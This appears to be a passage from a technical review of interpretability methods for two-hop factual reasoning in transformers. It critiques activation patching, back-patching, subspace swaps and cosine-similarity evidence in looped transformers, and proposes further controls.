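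Ghandeharioun and colleagues generated 1,104 multi-hop questions, but Vicuna 13B could answer both steps separately for only 46 of them. Patching produced the right answer for 50% of these, compared with 19.57% for the ordinary prompt and 35.71% for a prompt that asked the model to think step by step. They present this as a proof of concept and note that they used their knowledge of how each question was built.

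The comparison favours patching, because a question counted as solved if any pair of layers produced the right answer. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, so patching had 1,600 attempts at each question, while each baseline had one. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of succeeding by luck, 80% of the questions would count as solved. Attempts at neighbouring layers are not independent, so the true effect is smaller. The baseline that scored 35.71% also seems to use a different number of questions, since 16 correct answers out of 46 would be 34.8% and 17 would be 37.0%.

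Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching, which moves a state to an earlier layer within the same prompt. For example, they might save the state at "Imagine" after layer 15, run the prompt again, and insert the state at the same token after layer 5. The layers above then process it a second time, much as they would in a looped model. They tried this on questions that the models answered wrongly even though they could recall both facts. In 32% to 66% of these cases, depending on the model and the token, back-patching between at least one pair of layers corrected the answer.

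This result has the same weakness as the one in *Patchscopes*. A model with 40 layers has 780 ways to move a state from a later layer to an earlier one, and a question counted as corrected if any one of them worked. The models kept 100% of their correct answers under this rule, but that requires only one harmless pair of layers per question. Running the same search with random vectors or states from other questions would show how many corrections come from the number of attempts. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because only some layer pairs work for each question.

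At the last token of e1, most successful back-patches came from low source layers, where the model is still working out the first hop. Back-patching there may have helped it find the bridge entity rather than reuse it. At the last token of the prompt, successes came mostly from high source layers and low target layers, as expected if the second hop needed more processing. But the right answer was already decodable at that token in 33% to 65% of the cases the model had answered incorrectly, so some corrections may have strengthened an answer that was already present.

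The later paper *Racing Thoughts* (2024) reports back-patching results for individual pairs of layers in Gemma-2, using questions about words with several meanings. Choosing the best pair separately for each question improved accuracy by more than 30%, but no single pair improved accuracy that much across all questions. Many pairs gave modest gains, while moving late states to the earliest layers often reduced accuracy. The gains from single pairs are better evidence that earlier layers can use later states, because they don't depend on searching for a pair that works on each question.

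*Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) varied only the target layer, in models that answer questions about earlier sounds in a conversation. The donor state came from the layer where a probe could best decode the relevant information. Inserting it eight layers earlier improved accuracy by at most 7 percentage points. The donor state was the same at every target layer, so the information was available each time, and the result shows that the earlier layers could not use the state or did not preserve it. It does not support the paper's conclusion that the information is concentrated in the middle and upper layers.

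### Unnatural combinations and position mismatch

Patching combines states that never occur together in a normal run, and the combination can have effects of its own. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped states between a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. When the base model received the fine-tuned model's states after layer 12, at the positions after the text, its score fell to −0.48. The fine-tuned model scored −0.04, so the swap lowered the base model's score by much more than the difference between the two models that it was meant to explain.

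*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) applied back-patching up to ten times in models that process images and text. In all but one combination of model and task, accuracy fell after the first round. The paper attributes the decline to hidden states becoming less and less like those the model encountered in training. This is a reason not to treat back-patching as equivalent to looping, because a looped model is trained to process its own output again.

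In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined when unnatural states are a problem. They call a deviation harmless if it doesn't affect the computation being studied. For instance, if the next layer ignores the second coordinate, changing (3, 4) to (3, 40) doesn't change that layer's output. A deviation is pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, even if the model gives the answer the researcher predicted. The category depends on the claim being tested. A change that doesn't affect the answer may still alter the layers in between, which matters if the claim is about those layers.

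The atomic fact also has e2 in first position, while r1 is in second. With learned position vectors, the state inserted at r1 carries information about the wrong position. In a large model, it may also contain the massive activations of a first token. These could draw attention to r1 because its state resembles a first token's, or make the entity's contribution very small once the next layer normalises the state. A failed swap would then be weak evidence about the format of the entity.

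Replacing the average state at e2 with the average state at r1 would correct for this:

inserted state = h^i(e2) − mean of h^i(e2) + mean of h^j(r1)

The averages should cover many entities. The corrected swap tests whether later layers can use the differences between entities in the atomic fact, but only the uncorrected swap tests whether they can use the original state. If the corrected swap succeeds and the uncorrected one fails, the two formats differ at least by a constant offset, which may come from position. Putting a neutral token in front of the donor fact would help show whether it does, provided the model still answers the fact correctly.

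### Backup routes

A failed swap may also mean that the model has the information in more than one place. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word. Replacing the state at a single position had no effect in layers 0 to 17, because later layers could still get the instruction from other positions. The same replacement had a large effect in higher layers. At layer 27, it raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.38 in cases where the model had obeyed.

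In a two-hop query, the main backup route runs through r2. If the swap happens after layer 6, attention may already have carried "Lennon" from r1 to r2, so later layers receive Bowie from r1 and Lennon from r2. The original answer, Ono, may even have begun to form, which Zhang and colleagues guard against by also replacing the second relation. Another option is to insert Bowie's state at r1 after each of several successive layers. This prevents later attention from retrieving Lennon there, but it can't remove what r2 has already received.

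Text generation creates a similar problem. Ghandeharioun and colleagues replaced a placeholder token's hidden state with one representing an entity, then asked the model to describe that entity. The descriptions were less accurate when the state came from a layer above the fifth and was inserted at an equally high layer. The researchers suggest that as the model generated more words, it could still access the original placeholder in the layers below the swap. Symbolic facts avoid this problem because the answer is a single token.

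### Swapping only part of a state

Researchers often try to isolate a concept by swapping only part of a hidden state, but this can have an effect that swapping the whole state doesn't. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is −1 for Lennon and 1 for Bowie, but no later layer reads it. Changing the second would change the answer, but it is 0 in every normal run. Replacing Lennon's whole state, (−1, 0), with Bowie's, (1, 0), has no effect.

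Now suppose we swap only the part that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The difference between the two states is (2, 0), and its part along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this to Lennon's state gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is no longer 0, so the answer changes, even though the model normally doesn't use either coordinate to identify the entity. A full swap would also add the rest of the difference, (1, −1), which cancels the effect by returning the second coordinate to 0.

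*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes this as activating a dormant pathway, a problem Makelov and colleagues had identified. It follows their advice to swap parts of the residual stream, where the problem should be less likely, and looks for parts that vary independently of each other.

Recent results show that choosing the residual stream isn't enough. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping the state along it produces the desired answer. They proved that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of swapping the whole state, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the answer in the opposite direction. In the example above, the two parts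 have effects of 1 and −1, so the whole has an effect of 0.

On a task about film reviews, swapping the final residual state of Qwen2.5-0.5B along a single trained direction changed the output three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Training DAS to match that natural effect, instead of rewarding ever larger effects, removed most of the excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found excess effects at most places inside the network, including some where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. They note that researchers dispute whether dormant pathways explain the case that Makelov and colleagues described. Whatever the cause, the larger effect is not evidence that the direction isolates the concept better.

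The whole-state matrix is therefore the right starting point for two-hop queries. It requires no training, and the effect of swapping the whole state serves as a reference for swapping any smaller part. If swapping along a learned "bridge entity" direction works much better than swapping the whole state, the training method probably accounts for much of the difference.

### From possible use to normal use

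A successful whole-state swap shows only that later layers can use the inserted state. Suppose the swap succeeds at (2, 6), so the layers above 6 can use Bowie's state from layer 2 of the atomic fact. If the query never produces a similar state by layer 6, the model doesn't rely on that ability in normal runs. High similarity at (2, 6) in the similarity matrix would mean that the query does produce a state close to the inserted one.

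Swapping hidden states between two-hop queries replaces one natural state at r1 with another from the same layer and position, so the test depends less on unusual formats. If the answer changes to the one for the inserted entity, the model can take the bridge entity from r1 under roughly normal conditions. Together with a successful swap from the atomic fact, this is good evidence for a shared format.

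A successful swap still doesn't establish a shared lookup, because the upper layers could use the atomic fact's state to retrieve the answer from their own store of facts. Donor facts that never occurred as second hops in training can help test this. If (Bowie, spouse) is such a fact, a separate store in the upper layers should lack it, so inserting Bowie's state there should not produce "Iman". If the model uses a single store for both hops, the swap should work whether or not the donor fact occurred as a second hop in training.

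## The looped-transformer result, checked step by step

Zhang and colleagues used most of these methods in their study of looped transformers. They used swaps, linear fits and attention blocking to explain why an ordinary eight-layer transformer fails when the second hop is an out-of-distribution (OOD) fact. They relied mainly on similarity matrices to explain why a looped transformer succeeds. The evidence about the failure is stronger because it includes interventions they did not repeat in the looped model.

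### Why the ordinary transformer fails

Both models were trained on the same symbolic world of 2,000 entities, with 7.2 two-hop queries for every in-distribution (ID) fact. After 3.5 million training steps, the ordinary model had reached over 80% on Test-OI but stayed near zero on Test-IO and Test-OO, although it had learned every atomic fact.

Zhang and colleagues tested the first hop by swapping states. Suppose the query is (*Imagine*, performer, spouse), and another atomic fact, (Julian Lennon, father), also leads to John Lennon. They replaced the state at "performer" after layer 5 with the state at "father", and counted the swap as a success if the model still answered "Ono". They also took the second relation from a query with a different answer, so that "Ono" could not come from information already stored at that position.

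These swaps rarely worked early in training. Swaps using states from ID facts then succeeded more often as accuracy on Test-II rose, and swaps using states from OOD facts improved later, as accuracy on Test-OI rose. A swap counts as successful if the answer stays the same, so a model that ignored the state at "performer" would pass too. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, which rules this out. The trained model therefore represents Lennon in an interchangeable form after different first hops. The swaps don't test whether that form resembles the token "Lennon" in an atomic fact.

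For the second hop, they fitted a linear map from the state at the relation after each layer to the final state at the same position. From layer 5 onwards, the map predicted the final state almost perfectly for atomic facts, but at layer 5 it did clearly worse for two-hop queries. They conclude, consistent with the attention-blocking results, that the upper layers only convert a finished answer into an output on atomic facts, while on two-hop queries they must combine an entity with a relation.

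The linear fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Each entity is the answer to about 20 facts, so a held-out fact usually shares its answer with facts used to fit the map, unless the data were split by answer entity. Zhang and colleagues do not mention such a split.

A short extra phase of training provides better evidence that the upper layers can perform second hops on OOD facts once they have learned those facts in the right form. The researchers collected layer-5 states for entities and relations from Train-II queries, combined them into OOD facts, and trained layers 6 to 8 to answer from these pairs. They alternated this with ordinary training to preserve what the model already knew. The phase took 7,750 steps and less than an hour, used no OOD two-hop queries, and greatly improved accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO. But it gives the upper layers their own copy of each fact instead of having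 them reuse the copy in the lower layers.

### Sharing weights between the two halves

Looping should make the second copy unnecessary, because the second pass can look up everything the first pass can. The looped model trained for 1.2 million steps, about a third as many as the ordinary one. The table gives its accuracy and that of two models that keep separate weights but receive extra training on embeddings.

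| Model and data | Test-II | Test-IO | Test-OI | Test-OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, GPT-2 type, symbolic | near 100% | near 0% | over 80% | near 0% |
| Looped, GPT-2 type, symbolic (main results) | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Looped, GPT-2 type, symbolic (appendix) | not given | not given | 80% | 60% |
| Looped, Llama type, symbolic | 100% | 83% | 99% | 54% |
| Looped, GPT-2 type, Wikidata | 100% | 79% | 98% | 66% |
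| Looped, Llama type, Wikidata | 99% | 74% | 98% | 62% |
| Separate weights, upper half also trained on embeddings | not given | nearly 100% | about 6% | about 4% |
| Separate weights, each half trained on embeddings | not given | high | 25% | 15% |

The two sets of figures for the looped GPT-2-type model differ, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain why. The main results may come from a deeper model or a later point in training. Their looped models with more layers did generalise better, and a four-layer one reached only about 10% on Test-OO. The gain on Test-OO is large with either set of figures, but on Test-OI the lower figure is no better than the ordinary model's.

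The success on Test-IO is the best behavioural evidence of reuse. The model never saw these second-hop facts in a two-hop query, so it can't have memorised the answers. Decoding the looped model's states also shows that the answer's probability starts to rise at r2 in layer 6, during the second pass. Fu and colleagues checked this more directly in their own looped model by reading its output after one pass. The model got every atomic fact right but only 0.9% of the held-out ID two-hop questions, compared with 71.1% after the second pass, so it evidently combines the facts mostly during the second pass.

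A weakness remains on Test-OO. If errors on OOD first hops and OOD second hops were independent, accuracy on Test-OO would be roughly the product of the accuracies on Test-OI and Test-IO. For the looped GPT-2-type model that is 0.97 × 0.97, or 94%, but the reported accuracy is 84%. For the Llama-type model on symbolic data, the product is 82%, but the reported accuracy is 54%. An OOD first hop may produce a state that is good enough for an ID second hop but not for an OOD one. The similarity results can't test this because they cover only Train-II and Test-IO, where all first hops are ID.

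### The eight similarity figures

Zhang and colleagues report average cosines at two cells of the matrix. Cell (0, 4) compares the end of the query's first pass with a token embedding, and cell (1, 5) compares two layers that share weights in the looped model. The e2 columns use the r1–e2 comparison, and the r2 columns use the r2–r2 comparison.

| Cell | e2, ordinary | e2, looped | r2, ordinary | r2, looped |
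|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 0.3528 | 0.6796 | 0.4121 | 0.3141 |
| (1, 5) | −0.0028 | 0.8132 | 0.3052 | 0.8487 |

Of Zhang and colleagues' eight heat maps, the four for the looped model have higher values along a diagonal through the regions outlined in red. Cell (1, 5) is especially high in all four. The ordinary model's maps lack this pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sharing weights forces the model to represent intermediate results the same way as its inputs, so it can apply what it learned from atomic facts to the second hop.

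Three of the four comparisons support this reading. The exception is r2 at cell (0, 4), where similarity is lower in the looped model. The paper discusses the high value for r2 at (1, 5) but not this drop. The drop matters because layer 5 needs both the entity and the relation in a usable form.

The square of a cosine gives the share of a state's squared length that lies along the other vector. In the looped model, 46% of the layer-4 state at r1 lies along the embedding of e2 by this measure, up from 12% in the ordinary model. The share of the layer-4 state at r2 that lies along the embedding of r2 is 10%, down from 17%. So the bridge entity becomes much more like an input token, but the relation does not.

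The fall need not prevent reuse. Layer 5 could read the part of the state that encodes "spouse" and ignore the rest. The rest might come from the first pass, which applies its lookup to "spouse" before the model has identified Lennon, when the preceding token is "performer". The state may then contain the results of that useless lookup as well as the relation. Even so, the results support alignment only for the entity, not for intermediate states and inputs in general.

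Sharing weights does not guarantee that an entity's intermediate state aligns with its embedding either. In the looped model of Fu and colleagues, the state after the first pass identified the bridge entity but had a low cosine similarity with its embedding. That model was trained on two two-hop questions per ID fact, compared with 7.2 in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Its OOD entities also never served as bridges in training, so training did not push their intermediate states closer to their embeddings. Fu and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy with a looped model that adds a decoded embedding to the state between passes. Their results suggest that alignment helps a looped model generalise, but that looping alone may not produce alignment.

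### How shared weights can raise the cosine

The high values at (1, 5) have another possible explanation. A layer's update can include a vector that is nearly the same for every input, such as a bias term in a GPT-2-type layer. Layers 1 and 5 have the same weights in the looped model, so they would add the same vector to the atomic fact and to the query. In the ordinary model, they would add different vectors. The common vector could then raise similarity only in the looped model, even if the rest of the states did not match.

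To see how large it would have to be, suppose the two states entering layers 1 and 5 have length 1 and a cosine of ρ, and both layers add the same vector of length k, at right angles to both states. The new cosine is

(ρ + k²) / (1 + k²)

For r2, ρ is 0.3141 at cell (0, 4). Adding a common vector of length 1.88 would raise it to 0.8487, the value at (1, 5). For e2, adding one of length 0.85 would raise ρ from 0.6796 to 0.8132. These are rough estimates, because the real states may differ in length and the layer-0 comparison omits the position encoding.

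Vectors of this size are plausible. In the ordinary model, the cosine for e2 falls from 0.3528 at (0, 4) to about zero at (1, 5), although the bridge entity is still easy to decode at r1 after layer 5. The most likely reason is that layer 1 adds so much to the state at e2 that the original embedding becomes a small part of it. If layer 1 of the looped model also makes large updates, and much of each update is the same for all inputs, the cosine at (1, 5) would be high for any pair.

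Evidence from larger models supports part of this argument. In *Loop-μP*, Wang and colleagues compared the updates that successive 12-layer stacks add to the hidden state before training. When all 64 stacks had the same weights, every pair of updates had a positive cosine. When the stacks had independent weights, the updates were nearly at right angles to one another. The difference is large enough to change how the hidden state grows. The sum of 64 updates of length 1 has length 64 if they all point in the same direction, but only 8 if they are at right angles.

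These comparisons show that an ordinary transformer is a poor control for a looped one, because some similarity between passes comes from the architecture alone. They only compare passes on a single input, so they don't show how similar the updates are for unrelated inputs.

Mismatched pairs in the trained looped model would show whether a high matched score comes mostly from the entity or from a component common to the hidden states. For e2, the researcher would compare the query about *Imagine* with the state at "Bowie" instead of "Lennon". If Bowie's score at (1, 5) is 0.75, the matched score of 0.81 mostly reflects the common component, and correcting for it leaves a similarity of about 0.25. If Bowie's score is 0.10, the corrected similarity is about 0.79, and most of the matched score comes from the entity.

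For r2, a high score for (Bowie, birthplace) would indicate a common component. If that score is low but (Bowie, spouse) scores as high as (Lennon, spouse), the similarity comes from the relation and is not evidence of a lookup specific to Lennon.

Cell (0, 4) is less prone to the problem because no layer has processed the embedding yet. The value of 0.6796 for e2 is therefore better evidence of a shared format than 0.8132 or 0.8487, though the embeddings could also share a component. For r2, similarity is low in the cell before the shared layer and high in the cell after it. A common vector would produce this pattern, but so could a real match if layer 1 responds strongly to the small part of the state that encodes the relation.

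### Checks that the study did not report

The following table compares the published evidence with the other checks that a claim of reuse needs.

| Check | Published result for the looped model | What would test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched pairs | none | another entity, another relation, or both |
| Centring | none | subtracting the mean for each layer and position |
| Spread over instances | averages only | percentiles and intervals grouped by bridge entity |
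| Query sets | Train-II and Test-IO | also Test-OI and Test-OO, where the first hop is OOD |
| State swaps | none; the swaps are in the ordinary model | inserting another entity's embedding at r1 between passes |
| Training runs | no variation reported | the same cells in several trained models |

Zhang and colleagues do not state which query set the eight figures come from. The choice matters for r2, because only Test-IO involves second hops that the model was never trained on, but it hardly matters for e2, because neither state depends on the second relation.

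The 3% of Test-IO queries that the model gets wrong could also have low similarity scores without changing the averages much. Separate averages for correct and incorrect answers would show whether similarity at r2 is lower when the model is wrong.

The swap is the most informative missing test. Success with OOD facts would show that the second pass can use an input embedding to retrieve a fact that never appeared as a second hop in training. Fu and colleagues changed the state between passes and showed that its form affected the second hop in their model. Zhang and colleagues have no equivalent result for theirs.

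### Similarity between passes in other looped models

High similarity between passes is common in looped models unrelated to two-hop questions. In *Hyperloop Transformers*, Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim (2026) trained language models that run a middle block of layers three times. On ordinary text, they compared the hidden states of each layer in that block across passes. The average cosine similarity was 0.743 in a model with 136 million parameters, 0.915 at 579 million and 0.923 at 991 million.

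Zhang and colleagues' values of 0.8132 and 0.8487 are within the range that looping produces on ordinary text. The two comparisons differ because Zeitoun and colleagues compare passes within one run, on the same input. They also report no baseline from unrelated text. Still, their results show that a looped model can have similar states at corresponding layers without solving any particular reasoning problem.

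Zeitoun and colleagues also trained a variant with several parallel residual streams and a few weights specific to each pass. It predicted text better at all three sizes even though its average cosines were lower, at 0.738, 0.872 and 0.871, so more similarity is not necessarily better. Zeitoun and colleagues suggest that letting the states change more freely between passes helped.

Another of their results fits the increase in similarity at (0, 4). In both kinds of looped model, the states were easiest to decode as words at the end of each pass. This may be why the state at r1 resembles the embedding of e2 after layer 4. The first pass would leave its result in a form close to the vocabulary, and the second pass would start from there.

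Cosine similarity between whole states can still be a poor guide to whether a particular concept is available. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. One prompt asked about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, without naming Italy. Wang and Reid found the concept of Italy in the middle layers of both the second and third passes. They then carried the state from one pass to the next with a linear map based on the model's average response to small changes. The map did not preserve the concept across the boundary, although the cosine similarity of the states was 0.31 to 0.45. In an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-27B, a similar map did preserve it between layers where the cosine similarity was only 0.19.

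The likely cause is Ouro's training, which requires the model to predict the next token at the end of every pass. Wang and Reid suggest that each pass converts its results into a form close to tokens, and that the next pass converts them back through a non-linear step. The model still uses the concept, but the average linear map can't capture it. Their comparison uses one prompt, so the exact values matter less than the warning that most of a high cosine can come from something other than the concept of interest.

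### A repeated computation or a state that has stopped changing

Similar states in successive passes can mean either that the model is repeating a computation on new input or that it has reached a fixed point, a state that further passes leave unchanged. The two cases can look alike in a similarity matrix, but only repeating the computation on new input can complete a second hop.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, looked for fixed points in four looped language models. They compared the state at each layer with its value after 128 passes. The state settled quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama, but kept drifting in Ouro. In the models where it settled, each layer could have its own fixed point, so the state moved through the same cycle in every pass.

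Such a cycle produces diagonals because, if a block has four layers and the state repeats after each pass, layer 1 matches layer 5, layer 2 matches layer 6, and so on. We would therefore expect a looped model that has finished its computation to show a displaced diagonal in a single-run map. The diagonal in a two-hop comparison is more informative because the runs have different inputs, but that difference is more useful at one position than at the other.

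At r2 the two inputs contain the same token. Suppose the query's and the atomic fact's states there have a cosine of 0.95 after layer 1, because both represent "spouse". Suppose also that the query's states after layers 1 and 5 have a cosine of 0.90, because the second pass begins by repeating the first. The estimate for spread then predicts 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86, at cell (1, 5). This is close to the published 0.8487, although nothing in the example involves Lennon. The relevant figures are the value at (1, 1) and the cosine between the query's states after layers 1 and 5.

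The state at r1 starts as "performer". If it simply repeated, it would still resemble "performer" after layer 5, not the token "Lennon", so repetition can't explain a high value in the r1–e2 comparison. A high value there requires either a real match or a component common to both states.

Cosine similarity between passes can also approach 1 without the state converging. Blayney and colleagues tested untrained 12-layer looped models with several arrangements of normalisation. Some of these models also received the original input again at the start of every pass (input injection). Without input injection, none of the models was stable. Yet the cosine still became high in models that normalise the state only before each block, as GPT-2 does, because the state kept growing. If a pass adds an update of length 1 at right angles to a state of length 10, the cosine between the old and new states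 is 0.995. For a state of length 100, the same update gives a cosine of 0.99995.

Zhang and colleagues' looped model is a GPT-2-type transformer that makes two passes, with the output of the first as the input to the second. Its hidden states therefore have less opportunity to grow than those of a model with dozens of passes. Plotting the lengths of the states and the distances between them would show whether growth contributes to the similarity between layers.

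Small differences between passes can still have a large effect on accuracy. In *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) subtract the state after the first pass from the state after the last, then add a multiple of this difference to the last state before the model produces its output. This raised Huginn's accuracy on the programming test HumanEval from 22.56% to 31.71%. The method would have no effect if the first and last states were identical. Liu and colleagues attribute its success partly to the shared weights, which they argue keep all passes in the same representation space. The gain shows that states from different passes can be combined usefully, but not that a particular entity is represented the same way in each.

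For two-hop queries, the state at r2 must change during the second pass, because the model has to get from "spouse" to "Ono". Fu and colleagues read the model's output after each pass, which distinguishes this change from convergence. If the model gives the right answer only after the second pass, its state at r2 cannot have settled after the first. A similarity matrix can then help show how the second pass begins.

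### Alignment without shared weights

If a common format makes the second hop work, it should also help models whose upper and lower layers have separate weights. Zhang and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, they alternated standard training with extra training of layers 5 to 8, which received the embeddings of atomic facts directly and learned to give the answers. Accuracy on Test-IO rose from almost zero to nearly 100%. The training included the OOD facts, but no two-hop queries that used them.

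This result supports the idea that format matters. The upper layers learned the OOD facts from embeddings, then applied them to states produced by a first hop. Those states must have been close enough to embeddings for the upper layers to process both correctly. But the upper layers again had their own copy of the facts, so the result does not show that a model reuses a single store of facts.

The extra training also reduced accuracy on Test-OI from over 80% to about 6%, and accuracy on Test-OO reached only about 4%. The low Test-OO score is roughly what we would expect from the failure on OOD first hops. Zhang and colleagues suspected that learning each fact in two forms had interfered with the first hop. In their second attempt, they removed atomic facts from the standard training and trained the upper and lower halves on them separately. Accuracy rose to 25% on Test-OI and 15% on Test-OO,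 still well below the looped model.

These two models would make good controls for the similarity results. Their layers 1 and 5 have separate weights, so the architecture gives no reason to expect them to add the same vector. If a common format explains the success on Test-IO, similarity between r1 and e2 should be high at (0, 4). It could be low at (1, 5), since two layers can learn to process the same input through different internal features. A low value there would show that generalisation does not require the high similarity seen in that cell, the most striking one in the published heat maps.

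Another way to align the two roles of an entity is to train the model to repeat it. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added examples, which they call an identity bridge, in which the input "Lennon" has the answer "Lennon". In a model trained without these examples, they took the state at r1 from a first-hop fact and inserted it in place of the bridge entity in a second-hop fact. The model never produced the right answer, which suggests that it represented Lennon as an output differently from Lennon as an input. With the identity bridge, models without loops could answer OOD two-hop queries even though they had seen no two-hop queries in training.

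Yet Lin and colleagues conclude that these models take a shortcut from e1 to e3. They demonstrate the shortcut in a simple model that gives each token a list of scores for the possible answers and adds the lists. The scores below are invented but follow the pattern they describe.

| Token | Lennon | Bowie | Ono | Iman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Imagine* | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lennon | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
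| performer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| spouse | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The highest total for (*Imagine*, performer) is Lennon's, at 4, and the highest for (Lennon, spouse) is Ono's, at 5. Ono also has the highest total for the two-hop query (*Imagine*, performer, spouse), at 5. The model answers this query by adding three rows in one step, without first finding Lennon and then looking up his spouse, even though the rows for *Imagine* and Lennon are identical and so have a cosine of 1. The identity example makes Lennon's row score both Lennon and Ono. Training favours solutions in which tokens share structure, so the row for *Imagine* acquires the same association with Ono.

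This is a clear case of similar representations and correct answers without a second lookup. But the shortcut became less accurate, in both the simple model and GPT-2, as Lin and colleagues increased the number of first-hop relations from one to nine while keeping a single second-hop relation. They take this as evidence that both models rely on the same mechanism. Starting GPT-2 with smaller weights slowed the decline, which they link to closer alignment between layers. Accuracy also rose and fell with the share of bridge entities that kept their identity examples, so the models seem to have learned separate associations for individual entities rather than a general way to combine facts.

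*Feature Resemblance* trained a simplified transformer on the premises of an analogy one after another. The model transferred a new property from one entity to another only if it learned that the two were similar before it learned the property. In the opposite order, it fitted the training facts but did not transfer the property. The paper treats two-hop reasoning as a special case of this transfer, so when alignment appears may matter as well as its final strength.

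The shortcut is unlikely to explain the looped model's result, because Zhang and colleagues use 200 relations that can occur in either hop. When Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, tried the identity bridge with 20 such relations and no two-hop training queries, accuracy on both ID and OOD two-hop queries stayed at zero.

They had more success with a different change to the training data. For every atomic fact, they added a version with a meaningless placeholder in front, so that e2 and r2 took the positions that r1 and r2 have in a two-hop query. An ordinary eight-layer model then learned to answer queries in which both facts were OOD. The training data had to include both ID and OOD facts in the new format, along with ordinary two-hop queries about ID facts. The model reached full accuracy with 200 entities. With 2,000 entities, the number used by Zhang and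 colleagues, it improved more slowly and had not reached full accuracy when training ended.

So a transformer can use OOD facts as second hops without sharing weights between layers. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the common format lets the model process ID and OOD facts in the same way at the second hop, but they did not compare hidden states to test this. Their model would suit such a comparison because it has learned to answer atomic facts with a placeholder in front, which lets a researcher match positions exactly without giving the model an unfamiliar input. Its layers also have separate weights, so a high cosine between an early and a late layer could not come from both layers applying the same bias.
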